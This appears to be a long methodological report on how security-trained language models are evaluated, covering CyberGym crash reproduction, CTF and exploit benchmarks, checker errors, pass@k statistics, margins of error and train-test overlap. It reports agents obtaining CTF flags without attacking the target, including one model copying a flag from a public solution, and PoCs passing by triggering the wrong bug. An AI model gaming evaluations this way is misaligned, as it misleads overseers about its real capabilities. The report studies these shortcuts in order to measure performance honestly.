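Li and colleagues report an average gain of 23.76 percentage points across their three models, which they write as 23.76%. All three models were trained on the same trajectories, but the model that started weakest gained almost five times as much as the one that started strongest, and their scores ended up much closer together. The average would have been different with other starting models.

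Before security training, Qwen3.8-27B also scores higher on CyberGym than either of the other two models does after it. Moving to a newer base model therefore raised the score more than security training did for an older one. This is another reason to be careful with Xiaomi's comparison between generations.

OpenAegis scores 14.8 points higher than its teacher, GLM 5.2, does without the written instructions. Because the filter removes failed attempts, a student can outperform its teacher if it learns to do consistently what the teacher does only in its best attempts. The instructions probably helped as well. But the training tasks and CyberGym both draw on OSS-Fuzz, and any overlap between them would favour OpenAegis over GLM 5.2.

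### The scaffold and the cost of a test

Both groups ran each trained model and its starting model in the same scaffold. Li and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on the number of turns. The context window was 262,144 tokens, and the scaffold condensed the history when the window was 90% full. The team also ran other open models under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 70.74%, GLM-5.3 scored 80.6% and Kimi K3 scored 82.9%. The Feyospace models are strong for their size but score well below the best open general-purpose models.

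The handling of long histories has a large effect on the result. Yang and colleagues tested OpenAegis with three methods:

| Treatment of earlier steps | CyberGym score (%) | Attempts that ran out of space (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the oldest steps | 45.6 | 24.5 |
| Keep everything | 52.1 | 18.7 |
| Condense at 90% full | 58.1 | 7.0 |

The best and worst methods differ by 12.5 points, nearly half of the 28.5-point gain from training. The main comparison is still fair in that the untrained model used the same scaffold. However, OpenAegis learned from trajectories already condensed by the same procedure, while the untrained Qwen model did not, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the scaffold.

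Scores from the two studies should not be ranked together because the studies used different scaffolds and time limits. For example, the untrained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores only about half a point higher than the untrained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B despite having more than three times as many parameters, but it had one hour per task, while the smaller model had four.

Outside groups will find it hard to check these results because testing takes so much computing time. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers ten CyberGym tasks, which took about 100 hours of computing. The full benchmark would take roughly a hundred times as long. With only ten tasks, each one changes the score by ten percentage points. Li and colleagues built a 200-task subset for development, and its results for four models were within one point of those from the full benchmark.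 They used all 1,507 tasks for the final scores.

### Changes in how the models work

CyberGym allows repeated submissions, so a model could raise its score just by submitting more often. Both groups examined the records of their models' attempts, and neither found that this had happened.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 200-task subset before and after training. Before training, the model submitted more than one input on 49 tasks and more than ten on 20 tasks. After training, these numbers fell to 7 and 2. The researchers read the attempts with the help of two other language models and concluded that the trained model builds a better-targeted input before it submits anything.

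Yang and colleagues found that the share of attempts with five or more submissions fell from 10.4% to 2.0%. Across all the attempts they analysed, OpenAegis compiled programs with a sanitizer 1,795 times, while its starting model did so 155 times. This suggests that the trained model did much more of its testing on its own copy of the program, so fewer submissions do not necessarily mean fewer trials.

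OpenAegis also adopted the teacher's written procedure. Its use of the recommended methods for exploring inputs rose from almost zero to 1.32 times per attempt. When Yang and colleagues gave the instructions directly to GLM 5.2, its score rose from 43.3% to 46.5%, even though they cut the time limit from 60 minutes to 15. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught OpenAegis, in part, a working method that a good prompt could also supply. Testing the untrained Qwen model with the same instructions would show how much of the gain a prompt could achieve, but the reported tests do not include this.

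Longer reasoning does not explain the Feyospace gains either. On 65 tasks that all six models solved, the trained versions used between 13% and 18% fewer reasoning tokens than their starting models. These are the easier tasks, so the pattern may not hold for the vulnerabilities that only the trained models could reproduce.

### CTF and exploit results for the same models

The Feyospace models also improved on CTF challenges, though by less. Li and colleagues combined the results from Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and the XBOW Validation Benchmarks, a set of web security tasks. The combined success rate rose from 33.23% to 46.23% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 45.51% to 52.21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28.31% to 40.09% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

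Before training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better than the 122-billion-parameter model on CTF challenges but reproduced only a third as many crashes. Its low CyberGym score was therefore probably not due to a general lack of security skill. The model may have lacked a few habits that crash reproduction requires, such as testing an input before submitting it. Fine-tuning can teach such habits quickly, which may help explain the 41.54-point gain on CyberGym.

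Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rise from 21.28% to 28.19% was on NYU CTF Bench alone, where it went from solving 40 of the 188 challenges to solving 53. Li and colleagues also tested two models that other developers had built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with training aimed mainly at coding. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 19.68% on the same benchmark, while one of the derived models scores 23.40% and the other only 4.79%. Training on code can evidently damage performance on security puzzles as well as improve it, so it is hard to guess how much MiMo's coding tasks contributed to its security scores.

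Progress on working exploits was much smaller. ExploitBench measures progress from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of a program, using 16 checkpoints on five levels. None of the three Feyospace models reached either of the top two levels. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, on the exploit-writing part of their data. The share of checkpoints it passed rose from 12.96% to 19.05%. Before training, it never got beyond reproducing a vulnerability, and afterwards it advanced one level further in two cases.

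Successful examples were also much harder to obtain for exploits. Existing models could not reliably solve the team's 55 exploit tasks for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, so a human expert gave advice whenever a model got stuck, on average 3.6 times per task. The teacher model then rewrote the advice as its own reasoning. Execution confirmed working exploits for 32 of the tasks, though some of the decisive ideas came from the expert.

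## Checking that a counted success triggers the intended vulnerability

A PoC may crash a program through an error unrelated to the task, so detecting a crash is easier than attributing it to a vulnerability. Any weakness in a benchmark's rule for deciding which vulnerability caused the crash also affects the reported gains.

### The differential test and its two errors

CyberGym's differential test follows this rule:

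pass = crash on the vulnerable version and no crash on the fixed version

Wang and colleagues interpret a pass to mean that the PoC reproduces the vulnerability that the patch addresses. But a PoC that triggers a different bug can pass if the fixed version also repairs that bug, and a PoC that triggers the intended vulnerability can fail if the fix is incomplete.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, give an example of a PoC that passed without triggering the intended vulnerability. Task arvo-12312 concerns HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text using font files, and the intended defect is in the code that reads a certain type of substitution table. GLM-5.3 submitted a font with no such table, which crashed the program through an unchecked index in a different parser. The PoC passed because the developers had also fixed this second bug by the later version.

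The opposite error occurred in a task on rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images. The patch adds a missing boundary check to the code for red and blue pixels, but not to the similar code for green pixels, which the developers fixed later. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed the vulnerable version in the right place. It also crashed the patched version, apparently through the green-pixel code, so the test rejected the PoC.

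Wang and colleagues had already found some incomplete fixes. In their experiments, 759 PoCs crashed the fixed version of a program. They compared crash reports and inspected similar cases by hand, which identified 18 incomplete patches, and they replaced the fixed versions in those tasks. This method finds a faulty fix only if some model's PoC exposes it. Ding and Wu examined the source code for every task and judged that in 217 of them the fixed version keeps some or all of the intended defect.

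### An audit of all 1,507 tasks

Each CyberGym task includes a reference crash report, the sanitizer's record of the original crash. In an audit published in November 2026, Ding and Wu define the intended defect as the one behind this report. They check whether the description, the patch and the two program versions agree with it. A language model, deepseek-flash, assessed every task twice and gave the same label both times for 1,400 of them. Two experts independently reviewed the other 107, and a third resolved their disagreements.

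The audit labels 338 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent. In 205 of these, the fixed version still contains a defect that fits the description, so a reasonable PoC may crash both versions. In another 110, the description and the patch both concern a different defect from the one in the crash report.

To see how often a pass involves the wrong bug, Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 once on the whole benchmark, using Claude Code with four hours per task. The model could test inputs repeatedly on the vulnerable version, but only its final PoC counted. Of the final PoCs, 1,286 passed the differential test, for a score of 85.3%.

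A script then compared each passing crash with the reference report. If the error type and the three project functions nearest the crash all matched, the PoC counted as a hit. For nearly all the others, deepseek-flash traced the crash to its cause in the source code. The procedure found 1,187 hits, 89 PoCs that triggered another defect, and 10 crashes without a usable sanitizer report. Rejecting the 99 passes in the last two groups lowers the score to 78.8%. The 10 crashes without a usable report are undetermined, and rejecting only the 89 would give 79.4%.

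| Audit finding | Tasks | Passes | Passes on another defect | Score when the intended defect is required (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 | 39 | 90.0 → 86.3 |
| Fixed version keeps a defect that fits the description | 205 | 147 | 19 | 71.7 → 61.5 |
| Description and patch point to another defect | 110 | 70 | 28 | 63.6 → 34.5 |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 9 | 3 | 64.3 → 42.9 |
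| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 8 | 0 | 88.9 → 88.9 |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 1,286 | 89 | 85.3 → 78.8 |

It is hard to blame the model for the 28 wrong-bug passes in the third row, because in the standard task it sees the description but not the crash report, and it may have followed the description correctly. In the tasks with no inconsistency, GLM-5.3 triggered the wrong bug in 39 of 1,052 passes (3.7%), which is a fairer estimate of how often it does so when the instructions are sound.

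The differential test also appears to reject some correct PoCs. In the same run, 149 PoCs crashed both versions, and the audit classified 20 of them as triggering the intended defect. Counting those as successes would raise the strict score from 78.8% to 80.1%. PoCs that passed by triggering the wrong bug outnumber these 20 by more than four to one, so the differential test probably overstates this model's score on balance.

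### How reliable the verdicts are

The task labels are better supported than the verdicts on individual PoCs. In a blind review, pairs of reviewers checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the two assessments agreed. They overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked tasks as inconsistent. They found no errors among 40 tasks labelled as consistent, but a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.5%, or about 85 missed inconsistencies.

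The fall from 85.3% to 78.8% depends on PoC verdicts that nobody has independently validated, so Ding and Wu give no error rate for them. Two different bugs can produce matching crash reports, and a language model can misjudge whether two crashes share a cause. Xiaomi's team rejected language-model judges for its own training because their verdicts on the same PoC varied between runs.

The result also comes from a single run of one model, GLM-5.3. Li and colleagues measured 80.6% for the same model, also in Claude Code with a four-hour limit. That is 4.7 points below Ding and Wu's uncorrected score, so two groups' results for the same model can differ by nearly as much as the correction.

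### Matching the type and location of the crash

The checker in *MiMo-V2.6* matches the type and location of a crash and does not need the fixed version. The location is the function in the project's own code nearest the crash.

This rule would reject the HarfBuzz PoC, which crashed in the wrong parser. It would accept the rawspeed PoC if the error type also matched, because an incomplete fix no longer affects the result.

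But one defect can crash a program in several places, so the rule can reject a correct PoC. In one task, GLM-5.3's PoC crashed the program in a different function from the reference PoC, although both crashes came from the same stale pointer. The error type can also differ. In another task, a missing check for negative lengths caused an out-of-memory error in the 32-bit reference run and an invalid-size error with GLM-5.3's PoC.

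If Xiaomi's rule and Ding and Wu's read crash reports in the same way, Xiaomi's would wrongly reject at most about a third of the hits in Ding and Wu's data. Ding and Wu counted 1,187 passes as hits, of which 405 did not qualify through their automatic comparison of crash reports. Their comparison requires three matching functions and Xiaomi's requires one, so Xiaomi's rule would accept some of these 405.

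The rule can also accept a wrong PoC when two defects cause the same type of error in the same function. Xiaomi's training descriptions include the required error type and function. This reduces wrong rejections because the model can target the required crash location, but it also lets the model succeed by triggering any other error of that type in that function.

### Which changes apply to MiMo's CyberGym score

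*MiMo-V2.6* describes its corrections to CyberGym only in a footnote. The footnote doesn't specify how many tasks the team corrected or which features it carried over from its training tasks (the matching rule, the more exact descriptions or the compiled program). The new matching rule is the most likely change, since the team's main complaint is about the differential test.

A new matching rule could raise or lower the score, depending on whether it recovers more correct PoCs than it rejects. More exact descriptions could raise it substantially. CyberGym's descriptions are commit messages rephrased by GPT-4.1, with a median length of 24 words. The benchmark also has an easier level that adds the crash's stack trace (the list of functions active when the program crashed), and Wang and colleagues found that this greatly improved GPT-4.1's success rate. A description that names the exact error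 type and function provides some of the same information.

Supplying the compiled program probably matters less for a capable model, which can already submit inputs to the vulnerable program and, as Wang and colleagues observed, compile its own copy from the source code.

Faulty tasks alone can change a score by several points. GLM-5.3 scores 85.3% on all of CyberGym but 90.0% on the tasks where the audit found no inconsistency. This is another reason not to compare MiMo's 94.0% directly with published scores on the standard benchmark. Xiaomi's table also has no CyberGym scores for the frontier models it includes elsewhere, so it doesn't allow a comparison with them on the corrected version. The comparison with the previous MiMo model is safer if the team tested both on the same corrected tasks.

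### How wrong-bug passes change a gain

Working out how much a gain would change requires correcting the scores from both before and after training, because the share of passes that involve the wrong bug may differ between them. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 94%, and 2% of its passes before training and 8% after training involve the wrong bug. The corrected scores are 40 × 0.98 = 39.2% and 94 × 0.92 = 86.5%, so the gain falls from 54.0 to 47.3 points. These shares are hypothetical, not estimates for MiMo. The table gives the result for other shares.

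| Wrong-bug share before → after | Corrected score (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% → 0% | 40.0 → 94.0 | 54.0 |
| 2% → 8% | 39.2 → 86.5 | 47.3 |
| 5% → 5% | 38.0 → 89.3 | 51.3 |
| 8% → 2% | 36.8 → 92.1 | 55.3 |

Training could raise or lower the share of counted successes that trigger the wrong bug. If the training check accepts wrong-bug crashes, the model learns from them as successes, and the share could rise. If training teaches the model to analyse the described code before submitting anything, as Li and colleagues believe theirs did, the share could fall.

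A correction of this size would leave most of a large gain intact but could erase a small one. With the same hypothetical shares of 2% and 8%, the gain on CyberGym would fall from 41.5 to 37.6 points for Feyospace-s0 and from 8.7 to 4.8 points for Feyospace-s1. Ding and Wu's single run provides no share for a model before training, so an actual correction would require the same audit of both the trained model and its starting model.

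### Flags obtained without an attack

CTF scores raise a similar question because a correct flag does not show how the model obtained it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, from August 2026, examines 1,435 attempts by six general-purpose models at 240 challenges from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench. Two language models judged the attempts, labelling the steps of each one and looking for a genuine attack on the target before the flag first appeared.

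The models recovered 1,056 flags. They executed an attack before recovering 72.9% of them. They worked out another 10.9% in their reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivations. The remaining 16.2% had neither form of support. The environment exposed the flag in 151 of these cases, while only 17 involved recalling or looking up the answer.

In one Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target. It found the organizers' public solution online and copied the flag from it, without carrying out any of the steps against the target. Normal scoring counts this as a solved challenge.

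The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Counting only flags with an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These drops appear to be in percentage points, since the roughly 286 flags without an executed attack make up about 20% of all attempts. The stricter score probably overcorrects, because it also excludes the confirmed derivations, which arguably show real skill in a cryptography puzzle.

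The average reduction was largest on InterCode-CTF, at 29.8%, and half of the additional solves in Zhuo and colleagues' CTF-Dojo result came from that test set. But the study that measured these reductions tested general-purpose models rather than models before and after security training, so it cannot show whether training made unsupported flags more or less common.

These verdicts have more human support than the PoC verdicts in the CyberGym audit. Security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the flag appeared without a demonstrated attack. The researchers acknowledge that on very simple challenges, even a human may be unable to tell an attack from a shortcut.

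Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags with an executed attack as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely separated the two groups. The same command may be legitimate analysis in one attempt and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it. Developers who want to keep shortcuts out of their training data would therefore need to review whole trajectories, as Li and colleagues did with a language model.

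## Reading pass-at-k figures and their uncertainty

A model that solves each task on one attempt in five, on average, scores 20% on pass@1 and 89% on pass@10. Published scores therefore mean little unless the number of attempts is also given. The scores also have a margin of error, which depends mainly on the number of tasks and is wide for the smaller CTF test sets.

### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The standard estimate of pass@k for that task is

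pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts out of the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. A test set's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

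A simpler method treats the observed success rate as the true one, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. This estimate is too low on average, because an unlucky set of attempts lowers it more than an equally lucky set raises it. The formula with combinations is unbiased if the attempts are independent.

Estimating pass@k requires at least k attempts per task, and the estimate is noisy with exactly k because each task then contributes either 0 or 1. This applies to the pass@8 scores of Muzsai and colleagues, who made eight attempts per task. With sixteen attempts, the estimate of the same quantity would be less noisy. A task with no successes always gets an estimate of zero, but ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

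### Choosing among several attempts

Several other measures summarize repeated attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a CTF challenge. Three return the correct flag, and the other five each return a different wrong flag.

| Measure | What it records | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | Whether any attempt succeeds | Success |
| avg@8 | The share of attempts that succeed | 0.375 |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer is correct | Success |
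| Maj@8, as Muzsai and colleagues define it | Whether at least five attempts succeed | Failure |
| Best-of-8 | Whether the attempt picked by a selector succeeds | Depends on the selector |

Majority voting works for flags but not for crash reproduction, where two correct PoCs can be completely different files. Best-of-k equals pass@k if the selector always recognizes a success, and pass@1 if it picks at random. The score of a best-of-8 baseline, such as the one in *Mastermind*, therefore depends on how well its selector recognizes successes.

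Pass@k describes usable performance when the user has a checker that can identify a successful attempt. A competition website accepts or rejects a flag, and it is obvious when a model has gained root access. A crash is also easy to see, but a user with only the vulnerable program cannot run CyberGym's differential test, which checks that the fixed version does not crash too. In Ding and Wu's GLM-5.3 run, 1,435 final PoCs crashed the vulnerable version, and 149 of those also crashed the fixed one. Counting every crash as a success would have exceeded the benchmark's count of 1,286 by about 12%.

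Repeated attempts also increase the effect of a checker's mistakes. If a model cannot solve a task but the checker wrongly accepts 2% of its attempts, the task has a 45% chance of counting as solved within 30 attempts. A high pass@k therefore needs a stricter success rule than a high pass@1.

### Gains at one attempt and losses at ten

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of two tasks in 20% of its attempts. After training, it might solve one task in 90% of its attempts and never solve the other.

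| Attempts per task | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

A study of this model could correctly report a gain of 25 points at one attempt or a loss of 39 points at ten. The trained model suits a developer who scans once after each code change, while the base model suits a researcher who can run many attempts on one program.

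Reinforcement learning can have this effect because it makes the successful attempts in each group more likely. The model's attempts become more alike, and it may no longer produce an approach that occasionally worked on another task.

### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) argued that this happens in practice. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

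A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning if it tries often enough, so a high pass-at-k score may partly reflect lucky guesses. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one mathematics set. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

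Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. In their distillation tests, by contrast, a model trained on outputs from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model along the whole pass-at-k curve.

Their evidence is strong on the shape of the curves but weaker on the claim that every solution already exists in the base model. They tested that claim by measuring how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, using 16 answers from each model to only two competition problems. The limit of what a model can solve also depends on the sampling budget. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1% on it.

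Later researchers accept much of this account for ordinary RLVR. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics and found that ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They attribute this to problems on which every attempt in a group fails, since these produce no training signal.

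Cai and colleagues' alternative method samples each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability. It then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those problems and applies GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The teacher's solutions may account for some of that gain, which would be consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. Cai and colleagues therefore show a way to exceed the base model's limit, but they don't show that the reward alone is enough to do so.

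The case that training creates new abilities is stronger for agents, which see the result of each action before taking the next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with tools raised both pass@k and average@k by over 10% on two years of a mathematics competition. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) separately varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction within each attempt. Their trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics without tools.

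Suppose a task has five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then completes the task about once in 3,000 attempts, and has only an 8% chance of at least one success in 256. If training on easier tasks raises the success rate for each step to 80%, a single attempt succeeds 33% of the time. The base model could in principle have produced the solution, but not within a realistic sampling budget.

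Finding vulnerabilities is more like this kind of task than like a mathematics problem, and Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over many turns might get past the limit. But the security gains described so far can't show whether it does, because each is reported at a single value of k: 1 for CTF-Dojo, 3 for Pentest-R1 and 8 for Random-Crypto. Testing this would require full pass-at-k curves for both the base and the trained model, up to a few hundred attempts.

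The dispute matters less for many users than it may seem. Training that raises the success rate on a task from one in 200 attempts to one in two saves nearly all the compute needed to solve it, even if the model can't solve any new tasks.

### Thirty trials instead of one

Repeated attempts can raise a security score as much as training does. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym with one trial per task and a $2 spending limit, and 66.7% with 30 trials and no spending limit.

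The 37.8-point difference is close to the 41.5-point gain from fine-tuning Feyospace-s0, but it arose without any change to the model. An unknown part of the difference came from removing the spending limit. Thirty trials cost about $45, an average of $1.50 each, so a typical trial would have fitted within the limit. The extra trials therefore probably account for most of the difference, though the limit may have cut off long attempts at hard tasks.

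These scores also show why nobody can work out pass@30 from pass@1 alone. If the model had a 28.9% chance of solving each task on every trial, it would solve practically all of them within 30 trials. But it failed on a third, so its chances must be high on some tasks and close to zero on others.

Anthropic had assigned researchers to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, so the model is not an untrained baseline. The company reports that repeated attempts also helped much older models. With ten attempts per challenge on 37 of the 40 Cybench challenges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 35.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten, so repeated attempts do not always make up for a weaker model.

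Running more trials made an even larger difference for vulnerabilities nobody had reported before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5% of cases with one trial and in over 33% of projects with 30. A comparison between a trained model and a baseline should therefore use the same number of trials, or the same budget, for both. Full pass-at-k curves are expensive to produce. Thirty trials cost $45 per task, so running them on all of CyberGym would cost about $68,000.

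### Attempts inside a single run

A CyberGym score labelled pass@1 can involve many tries, because a model can revise and resubmit its input within one run. Ding and Wu note that the benchmark's leaderboard guidance requires scoring only the final submission.

Instead of scoring only the final submission, an evaluation can count a run as successful if any of its submissions passes. This is more generous because the model gets no feedback on how its inputs behave on the fixed version. With five crashing inputs, it must submit one last without knowing which will pass under final-submission scoring, but the alternative gives it credit if any of the five passes.

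*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* contains enough data to estimate the effect. It covers 360 runs on ten CyberGym tasks, in which the models submitted 3,501 different inputs. The first input passed in 165 runs, and a later one passed in another 55. But only 211 runs ended on a passing input, so in nine runs the model submitted a passing input and then ended on a failing one.

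| Scoring rule | Successful runs (of 360) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First submission only | 165 | 45.8 |
| Final submission | 211 | 58.6 |
| Any submission | 220 | 61.1 |

In these runs, allowing models to resubmit added about 13 points, while counting any submission instead of only the final one added just 2.5. The models had no compiler, so on nine of the ten tasks they could test an input only by submitting it. A model that can test inputs on its own copy of the program should depend less on resubmission.

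Most of the benefit came early. After a failed first input, the second passed in 14.8% of cases, and each input from the third onward passed about 3% of the time. Part of this decline comes from selection, since the runs that reached a third input were mostly on hard tasks. But some runs also stopped making progress. One model submitted 243 inputs that all contained the same formatting mistake, while another corrected this mistake after 27 failures and passed on its next input.

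A time limit also gives faster models a hidden advantage, because they can do more before it expires. The same study ran Qwen3.8-27B at two numerical precisions with a two-hour limit. The lower-precision version generated text nearly twice as fast and succeeded in 8 of 12 runs on the four hardest tasks, compared with 4 for the other version. Two of the four extra successes depended on its speed. But it succeeded in four fewer runs on the easier tasks, so the two versions tied overall.

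Feyospace-s0 resubmitted on 7 of the 200 tasks in the development subset, down from 49 before training, so more submissions do not explain its gain. Li and colleagues describe the base model as using the checker's feedback to search for an answer. Both trained runs with more than ten submissions failed.

A model that succeeds on its first submission does not need to resubmit, so a higher success rate would lower these counts by itself, but it cannot explain the whole fall. If success rates on the 200-task subset match those on the full benchmark, the trained model failed about 97 tasks and resubmitted on at most seven of them, while the base model failed about 180 and may have resubmitted on as many as 49. The trained model evidently stops after one submission on most of the tasks it fails, so its score might rise further if the scaffold prompted it to try again.

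Training can also change how many reasoning turns a model takes. On the 65 tasks that all six models solved, Feyospace-s0 took 54.5% more turns than its base model, while Feyospace-s1 took 28.4% fewer. A limit on turns could therefore affect a model differently before and after training, which is a good reason to vary attempts and rounds separately, as Zhai and Shao do.

### Margins of error

Even with the rules fixed, a score has a margin of error because the test contains a limited number of tasks. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is

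margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, with one attempt at each.

| Tasks | Score (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as in Cybench | 30 | ±14.2 |
| 200 | 84.5 | ±5.0 |
| 1,507, as in CyberGym | 85 | ±1.8 |

The approximation works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%, where the range can extend below 0% or above 100%. The study of local models uses Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For 12 successes in 40 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%.

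The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but CyberGym's tasks come from only 188 projects, and a model that can handle one project's file format has an advantage on all of that project's tasks. The true margin is therefore somewhat wider than 1.8 points if the score is meant to represent vulnerabilities in general. More attempts per task reduce the noise from individual attempts but do not make the tasks more representative.

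The margin also doesn't cover differences in how two groups run a test. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% on CyberGym in one study and 80.6% in another. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between two separate samples of 1,507 tasks, and it is even less likely to here because both studies used the same tasks. Differences in setup probably explain most of the gap. Ding and Wu used the developer's own service at its highest reasoning setting, while Li and colleagues ran the model on their own servers.

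### Comparing models on the same tasks

A paired comparison of two models on the same tasks uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest don't show which model is better. Suppose a base model solves 12 of 40 tasks and the trained model solves 18, a gain of 15 points. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 points.

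When both models attempt the same tasks, the uncertainty in the gain depends on how much their solved tasks overlap. If the trained model solves everything the base model did plus six more tasks, the margin of error shrinks to about 11 points. If two equally good models differed on six tasks, the same model would solve all six only 3% of the time. If the trained model instead gains 12 tasks and loses six, the net gain is the same, but the margin of error is about 20 points and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 24% of the time. Studies should therefore publish results for each task as well as totals.

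The totals are sometimes enough to judge whether a gain could be chance. Pentest-R1's rise from three to six Cybench tasks could easily be, since even if the trained model still solved all three of the original tasks, the probability of a split that uneven is 25%. Its rise from one to eight tasks on AutoPenBench is more convincing, with a probability below 4% whether or not the trained model still solved the base model's one task. CTF-Dojo's gain of 9.9 points over 323 challenges exceeds its margin of error, which is about 7 points without pairing the results by challenge. Feyospace-s1's gain of 8.7 points on CyberGym, the smallest of the crash-reproduction gains from fine-tuning, also exceeds its margin of about 3.5 points.

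All these calculations concern one finished model. If the developers trained it again on the same data with a different random seed, the order of the examples and the attempts sampled in reinforcement learning would change, producing a different model with a different score. Testing the first model on more tasks cannot show how much the two scores would differ.

Measuring how much scores vary between training runs requires repeating the training, and a few repetitions leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose three runs produce models that score 27%, 32% and 38%. Their average is 32.3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. A developer who published only the best score would report a result almost six points above the average. A study needs several training runs to support a claim about a training method rather than one particular model, and it should report all of them.

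## Checking for overlap between training and test vulnerabilities

A gain that exceeds its margin of error may still come partly from test tasks that resemble the training data. This is a particular risk in crash reproduction, where training and test tasks often both come from Google's OSS-Fuzz. It is also a risk in CTF studies, because organizers reuse old ideas and players publish their solutions.

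### Degrees of overlap

The table lists the forms of overlap from the most serious to the mildest.

| What a training task and a test task share | What the model could reuse |
|---|---|
| The same vulnerability | The working input, or the steps that produced it |
| The same defect, reported separately | The location and cause of the error |
| The same fuzz harness and input format | A way of building valid files that reach the code under test |
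| The same project | Knowledge of how the code is organized and compiled |
| The same bug class | A general approach, such as looking for missing length checks |

Training and test sets can share bug classes without undermining the test, because developers want training to teach a general approach. CyberGym covers only 28 types of crash, so any relevant training set will include some of them. Whether shared projects matter depends on the claim. Developers who scan their own program every week benefit from a model trained on its file format, but a claim about unfamiliar software requires a test on projects absent from training.

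When training and test vulnerabilities overlap, how much the model can learn about the test answers depends on the training method. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories shows the model complete working inputs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns nothing about the answer to a task it never solves.

### The common source of crash-reproduction tasks

OSS-Fuzz tests more than 1,000 open-source projects as their developers change them, and periodically checks whether each bug it has reported still occurs. Its old reports are hard to turn into tasks because the software often no longer compiles. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) solved much of this problem with *ARVO*, a collection of 6,138 OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities from 311 projects, each with the vulnerable and fixed versions, an input that causes the crash and the developers' patch.

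Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks from ARVO, using vulnerabilities disclosed up to July 2024. They collected the other 139 from newer OSS-Fuzz reports, up to April 2025. A developer who trained on all of ARVO would therefore train on about 91% of CyberGym.

A training set that excludes the benchmark's 1,507 tasks by identifier can still contain other reports of the same defects. Wang and colleagues dropped duplicate reports when they built the benchmark, recognizing them by a shared fix and similar crashes, but those reports remain in OSS-Fuzz.

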